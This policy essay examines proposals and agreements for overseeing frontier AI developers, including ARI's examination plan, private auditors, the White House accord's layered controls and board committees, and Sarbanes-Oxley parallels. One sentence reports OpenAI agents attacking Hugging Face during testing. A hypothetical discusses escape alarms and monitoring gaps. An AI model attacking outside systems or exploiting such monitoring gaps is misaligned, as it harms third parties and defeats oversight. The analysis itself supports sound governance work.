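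ARI's plan would also let senior officials order a developer to halt training, internal use or release if there was a danger that the standards did not cover. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. Unlike the European Commission's powers, this power would clearly cover training.

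Another part of the plan could stop projects more often. ARI thinks a developer should halt further development or deployment when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, until someone resolves the dispute. This puts the burden of delay on the company that wants to proceed, which makes sense for a severe danger. But almost any safeguard can be disputed, so a workable law would have to specify who can raise a dispute and how quickly the regulator must decide it.

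ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. If so, developers can't learn from one decision what the government will allow next, which is the problem Justice Frankfurter complained of in 1946. Published standards would help even if officials kept all the same powers.

This plan could run into the same problem as government inspections in Gujarat, where doubling the number of visits achieved little because penalties remained unlikely. ARI's examiners might have more influence because they would test models as well as inspect procedures, and the government could punish violations directly. But Congress would have to fund the hiring of people whom AI companies also want to employ, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

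### The case for private verifiers

Private verification has support from both people who want stronger oversight and people who want less government. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, presents it as a response to the federal government's failure to assess the risks of AI. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law.

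The practical argument for using private organisations is that they can pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods without waiting for new regulations. Several organisations may also try different tests on the same kind of model, so one may find a weakness that another misses. METR and Apollo Research were testing frontier models before any of these laws required it, and a regulator that ignored their experience would start at a disadvantage.

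ARI accepts part of this argument. It expects the government to have enough expertise but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. With five areas of risk and six developers, the second and third phases of its plan would need 60 examinations in each round, not counting repeat visits after an incident. Private firms would help with that volume of work even if the government made all the final decisions.

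ARI objects to the timing because it doubts that a healthy market of verifiers exists yet. A government without its own examiners would also have little basis for deciding which firms to accredit. Regulators have a similar difficulty with America's commercial ethics boards, because they still have no validated way to measure whether a board protects people. California nevertheless plans to approve its first organisations without building a public testing team beforehand. The Illinois law and the voluntary promise to hire an auditor in September's White House accord may create demand for auditors before anyone can tell which ones are good.

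Supporters of private verification can answer that Congress may never fund a corps of federal examiners, and that skilled auditors won't appear unless someone hires them. This is a good argument for starting with private firms, but a state could still assign the auditors itself and collect a fee from each developer to pay them. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it would mainly need to add the auditors' fees to that charge.

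If Congress adopted ARI's plan, it would have to decide how federal examinations affect state audits. ARI wants compliance with federal rules to satisfy any state requirement that is equivalent or weaker. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent third-party audits at least roughly as demanding as its own. In the first phase of ARI's plan, government staff would conduct all the examinations, and it is unclear whether Illinois would count them as a third party.

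## The White House accord and independent board committees

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should check the safety of their most advanced AI models. Each company is to set up internal controls and have an internal team and an outside auditor check them. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports. The accord does not require this committee to approve training runs or releases, so the committee oversees controls rather than reviewing individual cases.

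Six companies signed the accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

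### Four layers of checks

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". To see how they fit together, suppose a company is training an AI agent to find security flaws and wants to be sure the agent does not attack real computers.

The first layer is the controls, which here include software that raises an alarm if the agent connects to anything outside its test environment. In the second, an internal team checks that the alarm works, perhaps by simulating escapes. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. The board committee receives reports from the people running the controls and both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

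The controls must cover training as well as deployment, which is a real strength, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, which weakens the audit. If the company designed the alarm to monitor one session in a hundred, the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works. The accord calls for "robust" controls, which might allow an auditor to object, but it does not define "robust".

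Common standards could settle such questions, but the companies have yet to write them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies know the technology best, but each has a reason to resist a standard that its own models would fail.

### The December deadlines

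The companies signed the accord without firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the accord. The White House then set up an AI task force, which had adopted a charter by mid-October. On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement.

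| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027, as an aim | Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies "will aim" to hold the committee meeting by the end of January, so missing the date would not break a promise. The News International also reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

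The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards are, so it may start work with little to audit against, or it may help write the standards and later judge its own work. California's new law on AI auditors prohibits registered auditors from doing the latter.

By the December meeting, OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had brought in outside evaluators. Those evaluators may satisfy the third layer, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". Even so, the accord's dates make it easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but few outsiders could tell whether its controls were robust.

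### Overseeing controls without approving projects

Suppose the company in the example plans to release its agent on 1 March. On 20 February the auditor reports that the alarm misses one escape in ten. Under the accord, the board committee is expected to ensure that the company fixes the alarm, but the company doesn't have to delay the release until it does. It could release the agent on 1 March, repair the alarm in April and still claim to have followed the accord. By contrast, a university researcher whose study needs a review board's approval can't enrol anyone until the board approves the study.

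A determined committee could read its duty to ensure repairs more broadly and insist on a delay if the company can't fix a dangerous fault by the release date. Boards can normally overrule a chief executive, and they can delegate that authority to a committee. OpenAI has promised California's attorney general that its board committee can halt a release. The accord lets each company decide whether its committee has that power.

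It also has no sorting rule that requires a company to bring a model to the committee once the model reaches a certain size or shows a dangerous ability in tests. The directors may hear that the controls worked well last quarter without learning that a far more capable model will start training next week.

### What the law requires of audit committees

American companies already have experience with independent board committees that oversee controls and auditors. In 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires independent directors to oversee financial reporting at companies listed on American stock exchanges, usually through an audit committee. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company all have one.

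Enron also had an audit committee, and its chairman was a former accounting professor. But Enron paid another member, the British politician John Wakeham, $72,000 for consulting work in 2000, on top of his fees as a director. Under the Act, members of an audit committee may not accept consulting, advisory or other fees from the company except for their work on the board. They also may not be "affiliated" with the company, which rules out its executives and others who control it.

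The rest of the Act gives the committee support that the accord does not.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of members | Limits on fees and affiliation | No definition |
| Choice of auditor | The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | The company hires one, and may leave the choice to its managers |
| Complaints from employees | The committee must have a way to receive them confidentially and anonymously | No provision |
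| Advice | The committee can hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense | No provision |
| Checks on auditors | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms | No provision |
| Penalties | An exchange can remove the company's shares, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison | None |

Financial auditors also use accounting and auditing standards that the audited company did not write. Meta's managers can't meet with five competitors and replace an accounting rule they dislike.

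The companies could copy several of these supports without waiting for Congress. Letting the board committee hire and dismiss the safety auditor would cost almost nothing and would stop managers from replacing an auditor for delivering bad news. But no committee of directors is independent of whoever controls the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors, even under Sarbanes-Oxley.

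### Whether independent committees prevent misstatements

In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters compared the audit committees of 88 companies that had to correct their annual results between 1991 and 1999, without any allegation of fraud, with those of similar companies that did not. Companies were less likely to have to correct their results if their committee was independent and more active, or if it had a financial expert.

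Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) reached a different result on independence in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*. They compared 159 companies that had corrected their earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the audit committee made no detectable difference, but companies with an independent director who understood finance were less likely to have corrected their earnings.

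The two studies have consistent findings on expertise, but neither proves that experts prevented the errors. A company that takes its accounts seriously may both recruit an accountant to its board and keep better books. Most of the variation that such studies relied on also disappeared once the Act made independence compulsory for listed companies. The effect of review in human-subjects research is hard to measure for a similar reason, because nearly all risky trials must go through it.

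Fraud is harder for a committee to catch than error because the people who brief the committee may be involved in the fraud. Mark Beasley and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007*, examined 347 alleged frauds at American public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission named the chief executive or the finance chief as involved in 89% of the cases. Audit committees at companies with and without fraud differed little in size or in how often they met. The accord handles this problem reasonably well because the internal team and the outside auditor both report to the committee, so directors do not have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

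The closest evidence on auditing controls comes from another part of the Act, Section 404, which requires managers to assess the company's financial controls and, at larger companies, an outside auditor to give its own opinion. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could at first delay complying. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared similar companies above and below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the costs reduced the market value of small companies. Cost is a minor objection for the six signatories, which are far richer than the companies Iliev studied.

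The lesson about expertise probably carries over to AI. A listed company must disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert, and explain why if it has none, but the accord has no rule on whether anyone on the safety committee can understand a report on how a model behaves in training. A retired banker might be independent of the company and still miss an alarming paragraph in such a report.

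It will also be harder to find out whether safety committees work. When a company corrects its accounts, investors learn that the earlier ones were wrong, but a weak safety control may never cause an accident, or may cause one that the public never hears about. The incident reports that Illinois requires could eventually help researchers compare companies, although six companies are too few for studies like these.

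### The case for the accord and the case against it

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* gives the fullest defence of the accord. Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that a voluntary commitment can adapt as AI changes and that audits may find flaws in a company's procedures before they cause harm. If harm does occur, the audits could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or missed something nobody yet knew to look for. Cato also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence.

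The court argument is good, because a committee that received a warning and did nothing would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the accord sends the auditor's reports to the committee and does not require the company to publish them, so the public gets less reassurance than Cato suggests. Freedom to choose the auditor also has a drawback, since pollution auditors in Gujarat were much more truthful once factories stopped choosing them.

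Critics' most obvious objection is that nobody can enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a signatory for breaking its public promises. That could work for a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had falsely promised "robust" controls. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

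Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger. The accord does nothing about that race, and a company that stops to repair a control may still lose customers to one that does not. But a strong federal law was probably not an option in September. Trump opposed legislation, Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Zuckerberg said the accord was "a start", and its text states that turning the four layers into law may later make sense.

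The accord also changed the government's position. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Now that the administration has endorsed outside auditors, it will have a harder time arguing that a state law requiring them is unreasonable.

An earlier pledge gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary promises from AI companies, including one to have outsiders test the security of their systems. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment from a year later that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting about what the systems could do. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether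 they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes. Five of the six companies in the new accord were among the 16.

That suggests companies will do part of what they promise, especially the parts they already wanted to do. FedScoop also notes that it isn't clear whether they acted because of the pledge. The same question will arise for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed the accord. A new auditor or committee at a company that had planned neither would be better evidence of the accord's influence.

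### Voluntary federal review before release

The federal government has a separate arrangement that is closer to case review. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). It creates a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models". PPC Land describes the order as a full circle, because 17 months earlier Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed requirements on developers.

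Unlike the accord's board committees, the government reviews individual models before their public release. But developers can decline to take part, and the review comes too late to prevent an accident during training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026), which is unsurprising given that they could refuse the review.

Refusing may be harder in practice than the order suggests, if Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is right that the administration already blocks releases. Cato, which wants much less regulation than ARI does, has a related complaint that the accord leaves companies unsure when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with what tools.

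A company that has signed the accord need not submit its models for federal review, and if it does submit them, it need not show the findings to its board committee. A company could connect the two reviews itself by requiring the committee to read the government's findings before each release.
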